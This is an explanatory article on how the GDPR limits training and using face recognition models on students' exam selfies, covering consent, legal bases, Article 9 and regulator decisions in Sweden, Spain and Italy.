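# GDPR limits on training biometric recognition models with student data

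## How a recognition model is trained and which GDPR rules apply

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from physical or behavioural traits, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. Universities, schools and their software suppliers use it mostly to check that the person sitting an online exam is the person enrolled on the course. The software relies on a model, which is a neural network whose internal numbers a developer has set by running large collections of images or recordings through it. A finished model may recognise students, or a developer may use their images to build or improve one.

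In the EU, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018 and covers training a recognition model as well as using it. It has no chapter on machine learning, and the national data protection authorities that enforce it have dealt mostly with the use of recognition systems on students. The nearest thing to common guidance on training is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on common interpretations. The opinion covers the development of AI models, including the collection of training data, and their use. But the Board left several provisions out of its analysis, including those on sensitive data, reuse for a new purpose and impact assessments, all of which apply to training a face recognition model on student data.

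### One selfie, from camera to log entry

Suppose a student photographs her face at the start of term, a first capture known as enrolment. Software finds the face in the picture, crops it and feeds it to the network. The network computes an embedding, which is a list of numbers (commonly 128 to 512 of them) that describes the face in a format specific to that network. The system stores this list under her account as her template.

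In January she logs in to an exam and her webcam takes a selfie. The same network computes a second embedding, and the software scores how close it is to the template. If the score is above a set threshold, the software lets her in. Otherwise it locks her out or sends the picture to a human invigilator. The system then logs the account, time, score and outcome, and in some products the selfie as well. This process is verification (1:1), which compares one sample with the template of one claimed person. Identification (1:N) searches for a face among many templates, for example to find one person sitting exams under two names. A voice system follows the same steps with a spoken sentence, and a typing system with the intervals between keystrokes.

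Enrolling a student does not change the network. It adds a row to a database, and deleting the row undoes it. Training begins only when somebody copies the selfie into a dataset and uses it to adjust the network, which every other customer of the supplier may then share. This distinction between enrolment and training matters most for the law here, and people often blur it by saying that a system "learns" a face at enrolment.

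A template can be compared only with others from the same network, so a supplier that retrains its model must generally recompute every template. It can ask all students to enrol again, or it can keep their original photographs. Keeping the photographs is more convenient, but it means the supplier holds a store of student faces.

### What training does to the network

A network consists of layers of nodes joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the output is right most of the time. In recognition, the output is right when embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart, regardless of the light, the angle or the haircut.

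Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, describe two ways to train a network to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. The first adjusts these distances directly. The training program computes embeddings for two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. If the other person's embedding is too close to the pair, the program changes the weights slightly to move it away and bring the pair together, then repeats the process with another three photographs. This procedure reduces a quantity called the triplet loss. The second method, which Boutros and colleagues say underlies most of the best current systems, trains the network to identify which of the thousands of people in the training set a photograph shows. To do this well, the network has to form internal descriptions that distinguish individuals.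 The developer then uses the embeddings from just before the final classification layer, which can also distinguish people who were not in the training set.

Both methods need identity labels that show which pictures are of the same person, though a label can be a number rather than a name. They also need several pictures of each person. A network trained on too little variation within one face will treat a change of pose, age or lighting as a change of person, and will refuse genuine users. Neither method requires the training set to include the people whom the system will recognise, so a university can run a face check with a model that was not trained on any of its own students.

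Face recognition models are trained on large datasets. CASIA-WebFace, a research collection from 2014, holds about half a million images of 10,600 people. VGGFace2 has 3.3 million images of 9,100 people, about 363 each, and WebFace260M has 260 million images of 4 million people. The creators of VGGFace2 and of another widely used set, MS-Celeb-1M, have since withdrawn them amid legal and ethical concerns about such data. A university with 3,000 students and ten selfies from each has 30,000 images, about a seventeenth of the number in CASIA-WebFace and hardly enough to train a competitive model from scratch. Student selfies are attractive because they show the conditions in which the system will be used, with laptop cameras, bedroom lighting and faces looking down at a screen. Boutros and colleagues stress that training data must reflect the variation the system will meet in use. A supplier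 is therefore more likely to adapt or test an existing model with students' images than to train a new one.

### Thresholds and the two errors

No network separates people perfectly, so some genuine students score low and some impostors score high. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that the system refuses, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that it accepts. Laboratory papers usually report the false non-match rate and the false match rate instead. These measure errors per pair of images compared and exclude earlier failures, such as a camera not finding a face.

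At a false rejection rate of 2%, 3,000 genuine logins produce about 60 wrongful refusals. The university can reduce that number by lowering the threshold, but the system will then accept more impostors. In an invented but plausible example, a lower threshold halves false rejections to 1%, or 30 students, and raises false acceptances from 0.1% to 1%. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how many impostors there are. If 30 people in the same exam session try to sit for someone else, the strict setting lets through almost none of them and the looser one still stops nearly all. The strict setting also refuses 60 honest students, who make up about two thirds of all refusals, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating when cheating is rare.

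If errors were independent, a student who goes through ten such checks would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. They are not independent, because a poor camera or an outdated enrolment photograph persists from one exam to the next. The same students therefore tend to be wrongly refused repeatedly, while most never are.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better images or a better model, which is the supplier's argument for more training data. Measuring the errors also requires data. With one stored image for each of 3,000 students, a university can form almost 4.5 million pairs of different people, which is plenty for estimating false acceptances, but no pairs of the same person. Boutros and colleagues point out that authorities with one picture per person, such as visa offices, cannot measure false rejections on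 their own records for this reason. A university that deletes every exam selfie after the comparison has the same problem.

### Who answers for the data

The GDPR assigns duties by role. The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the ordinary exam check, the university is the controller and the software company is its processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which the company acts only on the university's documented instructions, allows audits, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends.

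Training changes this arrangement because a company that uses exam selfies to improve a product it sells to others is pursuing its own purpose. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, so the company needs its own justification. The university must also justify letting the company have the selfies for this new purpose, because doing so is itself a disclosure of personal data. The EDPB wants the parties to settle these roles before processing starts, and notes that development and deployment may involve successive or joint controllers. A clause in the supplier's terms that allows "service improvement" can decide these roles without anyone at the university noticing.

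### Is it personal data, and is it sensitive?

The processing must meet every legal requirement that applies. The requirements are ordered for convenience, but the order helps because the answers to the earlier ones determine how strict the later ones are.

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A selfie filed under a student's account qualifies, and so does its embedding. The EDPB confirms that information can relate to a person even if only machines can interpret it. Replacing names with codes does not change this as long as somebody can link the codes back to the people, and a picture of a face may itself identify the person.

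Article 9 forbids processing special category data, the sensitive kinds of personal data, unless a listed exception applies. Biometric data falls into this category when it is processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms unique identification. A stored photograph is personal data but not yet biometric data. The network produces biometric data when it computes an embedding from the photograph, and Article 9 applies if the purpose is to establish who is sitting the exam.

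Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, used to place only 1:N identification in the special category, according to the Spanish firm Broseta Abogados in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. In November 2023, the AEPD changed its position in a guide to attendance monitoring, and it now includes 1:1 verification, as the EDPB does. These positions concern the use of recognition systems. During training, the network processes faces to learn how to tell people apart in general, not to identify the people in the dataset, and it is disputed whether this counts as processing sensitive biometric data.

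### Choosing a legal basis

All processing of personal data, sensitive or not, needs one of the six grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests. Training a recognition model and using it can easily require different grounds.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Because it must be specific, a student who agrees to a face check has not agreed to the use of her image for training. A contract covers only the processing needed to perform it, and a student can sit her exam without the supplier improving its software for future customers. The public task ground suits a public university's examinations, provided that Union or national law lays down the task, but it is a poor fit for a private company's product development. A supplier that wants to train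 a model is therefore left with fresh consent or legitimate interests. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks, so a public university and its supplier may need different legal grounds for processing the same selfie.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data* (2024) set out the general criteria for legitimate interests, in a version that the Board opened for comment until November 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, it applied them to AI models. The test has three steps, and a controller must pass all of them:

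1. The interest must be legitimate, which means lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. Among the EDPB's examples is developing a system to detect fraudulent behaviour, and catching exam impostors comes close to that.
2. The processing must be necessary. It has to serve the purpose, and no less intrusive way of achieving it just as effectively may reasonably be available. If a model that involves no personal data would do, training on personal data fails here. The amount of data counts as well.
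3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned must not override the interest. This balancing looks at the nature of the data, the scale and context of the processing, its consequences, and what people could reasonably expect. Children and other vulnerable people weigh more heavily.

A supplier training on exam selfies would pass the first step without much trouble. The second depends on what synthetic faces or an existing model can already achieve. The third looks hardest, because the student gave her picture to take an exam, to an institution on which her degree depends, and the EDPB says that mentioning model development in a privacy policy is not enough by itself for people to reasonably expect it. The supplier may add protective measures to tip the balance in its favour, but those the GDPR already requires do not count as mitigation. The student can also object on grounds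 relating to her own situation, and the supplier must then stop the processing unless it can show compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for legal claims.

### The second lock: an Article 9 exception

To process special category data, the controller needs both a legal basis and one of the exceptions in Article 9(2), which do not include legitimate interests or performance of a contract. A supplier could therefore pass all three steps above and still have no right to process the data. Suppliers have a large financial stake in whether training falls under Article 9, because legitimate interests may suffice if it does not, whereas if it does they would have to look to explicit consent or a statute.

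Three exceptions could apply to students' data: explicit consent; substantial public interest, which needs a proportionate Union or national law with specific safeguards; and scientific research, which also needs a basis in law. Member states may add further conditions for biometric data, so the rules can differ between countries. In decisions on the use of biometrics, the AEPD for years generally accepted only consent with a real alternative, or a law that expressly provided for the biometric processing. In its 2023 guide, it concluded that if such an alternative lets people achieve the same end without biometrics, the biometrics are not necessary. Broseta, writing in Chambers, calls this a de facto prohibition and contrasts it with the approach of the EDPB, which has been willing to count a gain in speed when judging whether airport face recognition is necessary. The firm advises companies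 that want to use such systems, which may influence its criticism, but the divergence it describes is real.

### Principles that hold throughout

Article 5 applies even when the student has consented. Its data minimisation principle limits the controller to the personal data that the purpose requires. According to the AEPD's guide, products that record biometric data in far more detail, or far more often, than the purpose requires breach this principle. Storage limitation allows the controller to keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires. These limits are in tension with accountability, the controller's duty to be able to demonstrate compliance. For example, a log that holds a score but no picture is safer for the student but gives her less evidence if she wants to prove that the system refused her by mistake.

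Purpose limitation is the main rule that applies when a selfie collected for checking exams is reused for training. Data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Unless the new use rests on consent or on a suitable law, Article 6(4) requires the controller to weigh the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards. Checking exams and improving the exam checker are linked, and coded labels are a safeguard, so both factors favour compatibility. The sensitivity of face data and the student's dependence on the university count against it. The controller must tell students about any such reuse before it begins, under Article 13(3).

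In *Privacy-friendly Synthetic Data for the Development of Face Morphing Attack Detectors*, Damer, Fontanillo López and colleagues (2022) conclude that when developers reuse or share biometric data, the controller must go back to the people concerned and ask for explicit consent if the research exception is unavailable and the compatibility test fails. Their paper presents a synthetic dataset as a way to avoid this burden, which gives them a reason to emphasize it, but the legal sequence they describe follows from the text of the GDPR.

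### Assessment beforehand, rights afterwards

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk, and lists large-scale processing of special category data as an example. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, evaluate its necessity, its proportionality and the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. If the risk would be high without such measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six weeks. The controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes, and an assessment written for exam logins does not cover a later decision to train a model on the selfies.

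Article 22 may also apply if the system refuses a student entry to an exam. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions can be based on special category data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards are required in both cases. Many systems avoid the problem by sending low scores to a human, who then has to review the cases of those 60 honest students properly.

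A student who has consented may withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. After withdrawing, she can demand erasure, unless another legal ground supports the processing or an exception applies, such as the one for research that erasure would seriously impair. Erasing a template is fairly simple, but erasing her data from a training set is harder. Damer and colleagues observe that a controller may be unable to enforce erasure once others hold copies. Removing names also complicates erasure, because Article 11 excuses a controller that can show it is unable to identify the student, unless she supplies additional information. With faces, that would most obviously be another photograph, and somebody would have to run face recognition on it. What must happen to a model already trained on her picture is a separate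 question.

The table follows the selfie through the system and gives the rules that bear most directly on each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Use or training | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The system computes and stores a template | Use | Information to the student (Art. 13), legal basis (Art. 6), exception (Art. 9), prior impact assessment (Art. 35) |
| Exam selfie | The webcam captures a new image | Use | Data minimisation (Art. 5(1)(c)) |
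| Embedding and comparison | The network computes a second embedding and the software scores it against the template | Use | Legal basis and Article 9 exception; security (Art. 32) |
| Decision | The score passes or misses the threshold | Use | Accuracy (Art. 5(1)(d)), limits on automated decisions (Art. 22) |
| Log entry | The system records score, time and outcome | Use | Storage limitation (Art. 5(1)(e)), accountability (Art. 5(2)), access (Art. 15) |
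| Copy into a dataset | The supplier keeps the selfie for development | Training | Purpose limitation (Arts. 5(1)(b), 6(4)), new information (Art. 13(3)), supplier as controller (Art. 28(10)) |
| Training run | The program adjusts the shared network's weights | Training | Separate legal basis, with the three-step test for legitimate interests; Article 9 in dispute; review of the impact assessment |
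| Withdrawal or end of contract | The university and the supplier remove the student's data | Both | Withdrawal (Art. 7(3)), erasure (Art. 17), deletion or return by the processor (Art. 28(3)(g)) |

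## Skellefteå and Valencia: when students' consent does not count

Data protection authorities in Sweden and Spain have refused to accept students' explicit consent as an exception to the ban in Article 9 when a school or university was checking their faces. Consent looks like the easiest exception to use, because it needs no statute and the controller can show an inspector the signed form. The Swedish pupils were free to say no, while the Spanish students had no other way to take their online exams. Both decisions concern the use of recognition, but their reasoning also bears on whether a student could validly consent to the training of a model.

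### Twenty-two pupils in Skellefteå

Anderstorps gymnasium is an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered their classroom, and software compared the pictures with face images the school had registered in advance. The images and the pupils' names were stored on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cupboard. The municipality's upper secondary school board, which was the data controller, wanted to reduce the time teachers spent taking attendance. It estimated that a manual roll-call took ten minutes a lesson and that the cameras could save the school 17,280 hours a year.

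The Swedish data protection authority, then called Datainspektionen, learned of the trial from the media. It issued its decision, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679*, in August 2019. The board had argued that the pupils' guardians knew the purpose of the project and had given explicit, voluntary approval. Pupils could decline to take part, and teachers then recorded their attendance in the old way. Participants could withdraw at any time.

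Datainspektionen replied that free consent depends on the relationship between the two sides as well as on having a choice. It relied on recital 43 in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, under which consent should not serve as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. Pupils depend on their school for grades, student finance and education, and so for their chances of work or further study. Datainspektionen concluded that they could not freely consent to this system, even though the old roll-call was still available.

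The Swedish data protection authority did not rule out consent in schools altogether. It cited a government inquiry's view that consent could be suitable for photographing pupils for an electronic school directory or to show parents what happens at school. Attendance is different because the school has a public duty to check it and the record has consequences for the pupil. For example, upper secondary schools must report unexcused absence to the agency that pays student grants.

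Even with valid consent, the system would have breached the GDPR. The board said that checks had found errors in the manual roll-call and that, of the methods it had tested, face recognition best met the legal and project requirements. Datainspektionen held that a school can check attendance in less intrusive ways, so the cameras breached the principle of data minimisation in Article 5. It considered the intrusion serious despite the small number of pupils and the short trial, because the cameras filmed children in their everyday surroundings. It did not compare the error rates of the two methods, so the decision gives little guidance on how large an improvement in accuracy would justify face recognition, if any would.

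The board had also written a risk assessment, which listed the guardians' approval, the offline computer and the planned deletion of the data after the trial. From these it concluded that the sensitive data needed no special risk assessment. A separate project document did mention that the method needed a fairly large number of pictures of each pupil and a clear view of everyone present, and that a head covering such as a headscarf could make identification fail. A proper impact assessment would have covered what happens to a pupil whom the camera misses and who might be recorded as absent. The authority found that the board had not assessed the risks to pupils' rights or the proportionality of the system, both of which Article 35 requires. The GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects, and because the board could not show that it had reduced the high risk, it should also have consulted the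 authority before the trial, under Article 36.

The fine was SEK 200,000, out of a possible 10 million for a public body. IMY's English summary, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*, puts this at about €20,000. IMY counted the short duration and the small number of pupils in the board's favour. It also warned the board, which was considering further use, that this would probably break the law too. In June 2021 the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm upheld the fine and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, as the news service MLex reported in *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). A further appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court was still possible.

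### Valencia: no other way to take an online exam

The Valencian International University, a private university in Spain, used a much more extensive system. Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams* summarises a press account of it. Software analysed each student's face continuously during the exam to confirm her identity. It also recorded her screen and detected which programs were running, while a second camera scanned the room for other people and forbidden material.

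Continuous checking catches a student who logs in and then lets someone else take her place, which a single check at the start would miss. It also creates more chances for error. A system that makes one comparison a minute during a two-hour exam, with a false rejection rate of 2%, will wrongly reject each honest student an average of 2.4 times. A real product would probably combine several scores before raising an alarm, but someone still has to decide how many failures are suspicious and review the flagged cases.

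After a complaint, the AEPD examined the system in resolution PS-00067-2024. It found that the university had breached the general principles of data processing and had no legal basis for the processing, according to MLex's *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations* (2025). The AEPD fined the university €300,000 and €350,000, a total of €650,000. *Data Protection Authority fines university €750,000 for its use of biometric data* (2026), a press release from ANECA, Spain's agency for quality in higher education, gives the same two amounts, but its headline gets the total wrong.

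The AEPD rejected the students' consent because they had no "real and effective alternative" (quoted by ANECA). The software was the only permitted method of taking online exams. A student could refuse to have her face processed only by giving up the online exam, so her agreement was little evidence that she accepted the processing.

The university should have expected this, because the AEPD had already published a report on face recognition in online exams during the pandemic. Identity Week's *Spanish data protection authority publishes paper on face recognition* summarises the AEPD's position that consent is valid only if students have an alternative, such as identification in person. Chambers reports that the AEPD used to allow the technology in university exams only if students could choose to sit them in person.

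The authority also objected that face recognition was not necessary. The Spanish law firm Letslaw reports that the AEPD did not accept it in exams, especially where less intrusive means exist. For example, an invigilator could compare a student's face with her identity card over a video call without producing biometric data. The university argued that it pseudonymised all the data and deleted them quickly, though it conceded that the risk to students was high. These measures reduce the harm from a leak but do not provide a legal basis for processing the data.

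Privacy International calls the outcome a ban, and reports that the AEPD wants clear and specific legislation before any university uses face recognition to supervise exams. The resolution penalises one university for one system, but in practice it affects others because ANECA now requires universities to comply with the AEPD's criteria when it accredits their degrees. For programmes that use biometric tools, ANECA also requires proof that the university has registered an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A university that ignores the AEPD may have trouble getting its degrees accredited, which could harm it far more than a fine.

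### What makes consent free

Article 7 and recitals 42 and 43 of the GDPR contain the general rules on free consent. Together with the two decisions, these rules lead to four conditions.

The student must have an alternative that she could reasonably choose. The AEPD's latest statement on this is in a guide to biometric access control in buildings, published on 3 December 2026. El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), a report in a Spanish legal journal, explains that the alternative must be real but need not be identical to the biometric system. It must still give the student the same exam and the same credit, and require a comparable amount of time and money. An exam hall in Valencia is a fair alternative for somebody who lives nearby, but a student who chose an online degree because she lives in the Canary Islands would have to buy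 a flight.

Under Recital 42, consent is not freely given if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. For employees, the December guide requires an alternative that the AEPD's announcement (2026) describes as "without burdens or penalties". Students depend on their university much as employees depend on an employer, so the same standard seems right for them. Charging a student for a human invigilator would breach it, as would telling the examiner that the student had declined the face check.

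Each purpose needs separate consent. A single box for "identity checks and service improvement" forces the student to accept model training to take her exam, and a separate box that the supplier has already ticked does not count as consent either. The AEPD applies the same principle to schools in *CRITERIOS PARA EL TRATAMIENTO DE DATOS PERSONALES EN CENTROS EDUCATIVOS*, its criteria for handling pupils' data. Schools generally don't need consent for the data they use in teaching. For purposes that need consent, such as publishing pictures of pupils online, they must explain each purpose clearly and let families refuse it individually.

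Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a student can consent with one click at login, making her write to the data protection officer to withdraw would not be adequate.

Under the strict view of necessity in the 2023 guide from Spain's AEPD, a controller that offered an alternative to obtain valid consent weakened its own argument that biometrics were necessary. El Derecho reports that under the December 2026 guide, the existence of a card or a code no longer makes biometrics unnecessary by itself, and the controller must instead check and document whether a less intrusive method would be equally effective. A university could now argue that checking an identity card once does not detect a change of candidate halfway through an exam. The new guide covers access to premises, though, and the AEPD still holds that in some sectors consent is not enough and the legislature must act.

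Suppliers object that offering a non-biometric alternative weakens security. Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator's biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme* reports that AVPA, a trade association, made this argument after an AEPD decision about a digital identity app. In AVPA's view, providers must either offer a route without biometrics, which removes an important protection, or accept that their users' consent is invalid. In an exam, an impostor could likewise choose whichever check was easier to fool. The objection has some force, but it assumes that the alternative is weaker. A supervised exam hall costs more than a webcam in a bedroom, but it is at least as hard to cheat in.

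The school in Skellefteå came close to meeting all four conditions and still lost. The Spanish authority treats a real alternative as especially important in making consent free. The Swedish authority also considers the relationship between school and pupil, and does not regard an alternative as enough when a school uses its power to monitor pupils. A 17-year-old who refuses has to do so in front of the people who grade her, and neither she nor her parents can be sure that nobody will hold it against her. That is a reason for the Swedish view, though it can seem paternalistic to override families who were content with the system.

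### Parents, pupils and the 2026 schools guide

A parent's signature does not necessarily make consent valid for a minor. In Skellefteå the guardians had signed, but their consent did not count because the pupils depended on the school. The GDPR sets a fixed age for consent only in Article 8, which covers online services offered directly to a child. That age is 16, and member states may lower it to 13. For a camera in a classroom, whether the pupil or the parent must consent depends on national law and the pupil's maturity.

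The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the ICO, has reprimanded a school over face recognition. The school wrote to parents in March 2023 to let them opt their children out, then treated silence as consent until November, according to Biometric Update's *UK school reprimanded by ICO for using facial recognition without DPIA*. The law requires people to opt in, and most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. Biometric Update's *Scottish schools' canteen facial recognition 'likely infringed' GDPR* reports that the ICO also told a Scottish council that its scheme for pupils to pay for lunch with their faces had probably infringed the law. More than 2,000 pupils at nine schools had enrolled. These cases also concern using face recognition rather than training it.

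Spain's newest guidance for schools is the AEPD's guide to data protection in education, published on 30 November 2026. The announcement (AEPD, 2026) lists biometric data among the new topics and states that emotion recognition of pupils and discriminatory profiling are prohibited. Chiappe (2026) explains in *Spanish data protection agency bans teachers from checking pupils' mobile phones* that schools may not use cameras that analyse faces for emotions or software that interprets a pupil's tone of voice. The systems in Skellefteå and Valencia established who somebody was rather than how they felt, so the ban on emotion recognition does not settle whether a school may verify identity.

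The guide's rules on AI tools come closer to the question of training. Chiappe reports that teachers may not use photographs, videos or voice recordings of real pupils to generate AI content without an appropriate legal basis and prior notice. They also may not enter pupils' personal information into freely available AI tools on their own initiative, without a legal basis or the controller's authorisation. Generating content differs from training a recognition model, but a teacher who may not upload a class photograph to make a poster could hardly give the same photograph to a software company for product development.

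### Could a student consent to training alone?

Suppose a university has already published its exam results. The supplier then asks each student, on a separate page, whether it may use her exam selfies to train its face recognition model. The default answer is no, and the university never learns who agreed. A student who declines keeps her grade and takes her next exam in the same way.

On paper, consent to training meets the conditions better than consent to the exam check could. Students lose nothing by refusing, and the request has a single purpose. The security objection does not apply either, because one student's refusal to contribute pictures does not help an impostor. Withdrawing consent is only partly as easy as giving it. A button can remove the selfies from future training runs, but it does not undo the changes earlier runs made to the network.

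The best argument for letting students consent to training comes from the Skellefteå decision. Datainspektionen called attendance checks a one-sided control measure and distinguished them from school photographs, for which consent might be valid. Training resembles the photographs because it does not monitor the student or produce a record that the school acts on. The request also comes from a company, not the institution that grades the student, although it may look like the university's own request if it appears in the university's exam portal.

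However, the authority also concludes, much more broadly, that pupils cannot give free consent "within the framework of school activities". Read literally, this would rule out consent to training, but it would also rule out the school photographs that the same decision accepts, so the narrower reading is more convincing. A more serious difficulty is that the student has to trust the university to keep her answer secret. If she has a misconduct case pending, or has failed a face check and fears failing another, she may agree in order to appear cooperative. School photographs are also an imperfect comparison, because they serve the pupils and their families, while training mainly benefits a company.

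For adult students, consent on these terms could probably be valid if the selfies were lawfully collected. In Valencia they were not, and agreeing to training afterwards would not have made the compulsory face check lawful. A supplier could avoid this problem by asking volunteers to take new pictures at home, with the same laptops and lighting that they use for exams. The case for valid consent is much weaker for school pupils, because they are younger and still depend on the school even if a parent agrees. Even with valid consent, the supplier must still show that it needs these pictures to comply with Article 5, the requirement that the Skellefteå board failed to meet.

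Relying on consent also limits how much data the supplier can use. If a fifth of 3,000 students agree and each contributes ten selfies, the supplier gets 6,000 images, little more than 1% of the size of CASIA-WebFace. That is very little for training, but the images form 27,000 same-person pairs, which would be useful for measuring false rejections. But the volunteers may not be typical. If students with headscarves decline more often, perhaps because face checks have already failed to recognise them, the supplier's tests will underestimate how often the system rejects them, and the supplier will lack consent to use the pictures that would reveal the error.

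## Catalonia, Italy and Germany: online exams and grounds other than consent

Because students' consent often fails as a legal basis, some universities have tried other arguments. The Open University of Catalonia relied on its contract with students and its legitimate interest in preventing fraud. Bocconi University in Milan denied that it processed biometric data at all. The Italian online university eCampus cited the public interest after the regulator challenged its use of consent, and the University of Erfurt in Germany argued, among other things, that a student had already published her face on Instagram. None of these arguments succeeded. All four cases concern using recognition on students, not training models, but they matter to a supplier hoping to train a model on exam recordings because they determine whether a university collected those recordings lawfully.

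### The Open University of Catalonia: contract and legitimate interest

The Open University of Catalonia, which teaches online, was behind TeSLA, a research project on recognising students by face, voice and typing. In January 2022 it began using face recognition in its final tests. Students photographed their faces in advance, and software compared the pictures with their identity documents and with images captured during the test. By mid-May, 31,501 of the 75,024 students enrolled that semester had taken tests this way. Students who did not register their faces received the grade "not presented", unless they belonged to one of a few exempt groups, such as blind students, or could justify a manual check.

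Five people complained about the university, and the Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Resolution of sanctioning procedure no. PS 41/2022* records its defence. The university argued that checking who sat the test was part of performing the enrolment contract, and that detecting fraud was its legitimate interest, which it had weighed against the interests of students. It had chosen not to rely on consent because students might not be able to give it freely.

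Neither contract nor legitimate interest is an exception under Article 9, so the defence could work only if the data fell outside that article. The university argued that a 1:1 check merely confirms a claimed identity and does not "uniquely identify" anyone. It cited a 2012 opinion from the EU regulators' former working party and a report by Spain's AEPD. The Catalan authority replied that the opinion predated the GDPR, which made biometric data a special category, and that confirming an identity also identifies a person uniquely. The AEPD had concluded in its report that face recognition in online exams falls under Article 9.

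That decided the case, because the university had not invoked any Article 9 exception and the authority found none that applied. The authority still examined the university's two grounds under Article 6. It accepted that face recognition can show whether the right person is taking a test, but held that less intrusive methods were equally suitable. As evidence, it noted that the university had managed without the tool until January 2022 and that fewer than half of its students had used it since. This evidence shows that the university could hold exams without face recognition, but not how many impostors went undetected. Only a limited number of courses had such tests, so the 43,523 students who had not used the tool may have had a different kind of assessment.

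The authority cited recital 47 of the GDPR, under which preventing fraud is a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary. It found that face recognition was not strictly necessary, and that the sensitivity of the data and the intrusion into students' private lives weighed against the university.

The fine was €20,000, or about 63 cents per student. The authority gave the university credit for carrying out an impact assessment, but counted three earlier sanctions against it. The university also had to offer an alternative to face recognition. It first proposed to tell applicants about face recognition before they enrolled and to turn away those who objected. The authority refused, because this would only move the compulsion from the exam to enrolment. It accepted the university's second proposal, an exam in person or a live oral exam without biometrics, provided that students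 could choose between the two. Anyone who preferred face recognition had to give explicit consent, the legal ground the university had avoided, and the university had to ensure that this consent was free.

### Bocconi and the human reviewer

Bocconi, a private university, used software from the American company Respondus during the pandemic. One module stopped students from opening other programs. The other monitored them by webcam, recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements, and sent the professor a report that flagged anomalies. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, a student complained. In September 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the university €200,000.

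Bocconi had argued that the only identification took place when a professor looked at the student's first photograph. But Respondus had stated that its software made a template of the face to check that the same person stayed in front of the screen, according to *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021). The article was written by campaigners against biometric surveillance and published by the digital rights network EDRi. The Garante concluded that Bocconi was processing biometric data and that no Italian law expressly authorised this for exams. It also rejected consent as a legal basis, because of the imbalance between students and a university that awards legally recognised degrees.

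Besides the face template, the Garante objected to the analysis of students' behaviour, which it classed as profiling even though a teacher made the final assessment. It thought such monitoring could affect students emotionally, which could make the anomaly reports less accurate and indirectly influence the exam result. For example, a nervous student may look away from the screen more often, and the software may flag this.

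Exam software falls under Article 9 if its analysis allows or confirms a student's identification, even when a human checks the result, according to the Corte di Cassazione's *Riservatezza* (2024), the official summary of an order by Italy's highest court in a case about exam monitoring. This includes software presented as an aid to a human invigilator, as many suppliers describe theirs. Constructor's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026), a page from a company that sells a product in this market, reports that Bocconi's fine later fell to €150,000.

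Bocconi now identifies students more simply in exams on campus. Under its privacy notice (Bocconi University, 2025), they show a university card or identity document, even when they write the exam on their own laptops. This method relies on students being in the room, so it does not solve the problem of identifying someone at home.

### Why the public interest needs a specific law

The substantial public interest exception in Article 9(2)(g) requires a proportionate Union or national law with specific safeguards. Preventing exam fraud may well count as such an interest, since patients and employers rely on degrees. But a university cannot supply the law itself, because it would then be judging whether its own need to catch impostors outweighed its students' rights. A legislature has to make that decision in public, which lets students see in advance what a university may do with their faces.

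Where the GDPR requires a law, it need not be an act of parliament unless the national constitution requires one (recital 41). The Catalan Data Protection Authority held that Spain's constitution does require one for this processing, because it limits a fundamental right. The authority found no statute that allowed universities to process biometric data for online assessment.

The requirement is less strict for ordinary personal data. Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues compare European decisions on exam monitoring in *From data subjects to data suspects*. Most of the decisions they reviewed accepted that holding monitored online exams can be a task in the public interest under Article 6. A Dutch judge dismissed the students' claim, holding that the law need only set out the task's main features. A general duty to hold exams may therefore justify filming a student, but comparing her face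 with a template requires a law that provides for it.

eCampus had no such law. In spring 2024 it ran online classes of 400 to 500 people for future teachers, who had to attend to qualify. At first students confirmed their presence by clicking on a pop-up. Because a click does not prove who is clicking, the university introduced face recognition, which the lecturer could trigger at any point, several times a lesson. It told the regulator that students consented, and were free to do so because they could take the course elsewhere. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026) rejects this argument, because a student's freedom would then depend on what other universities offered.

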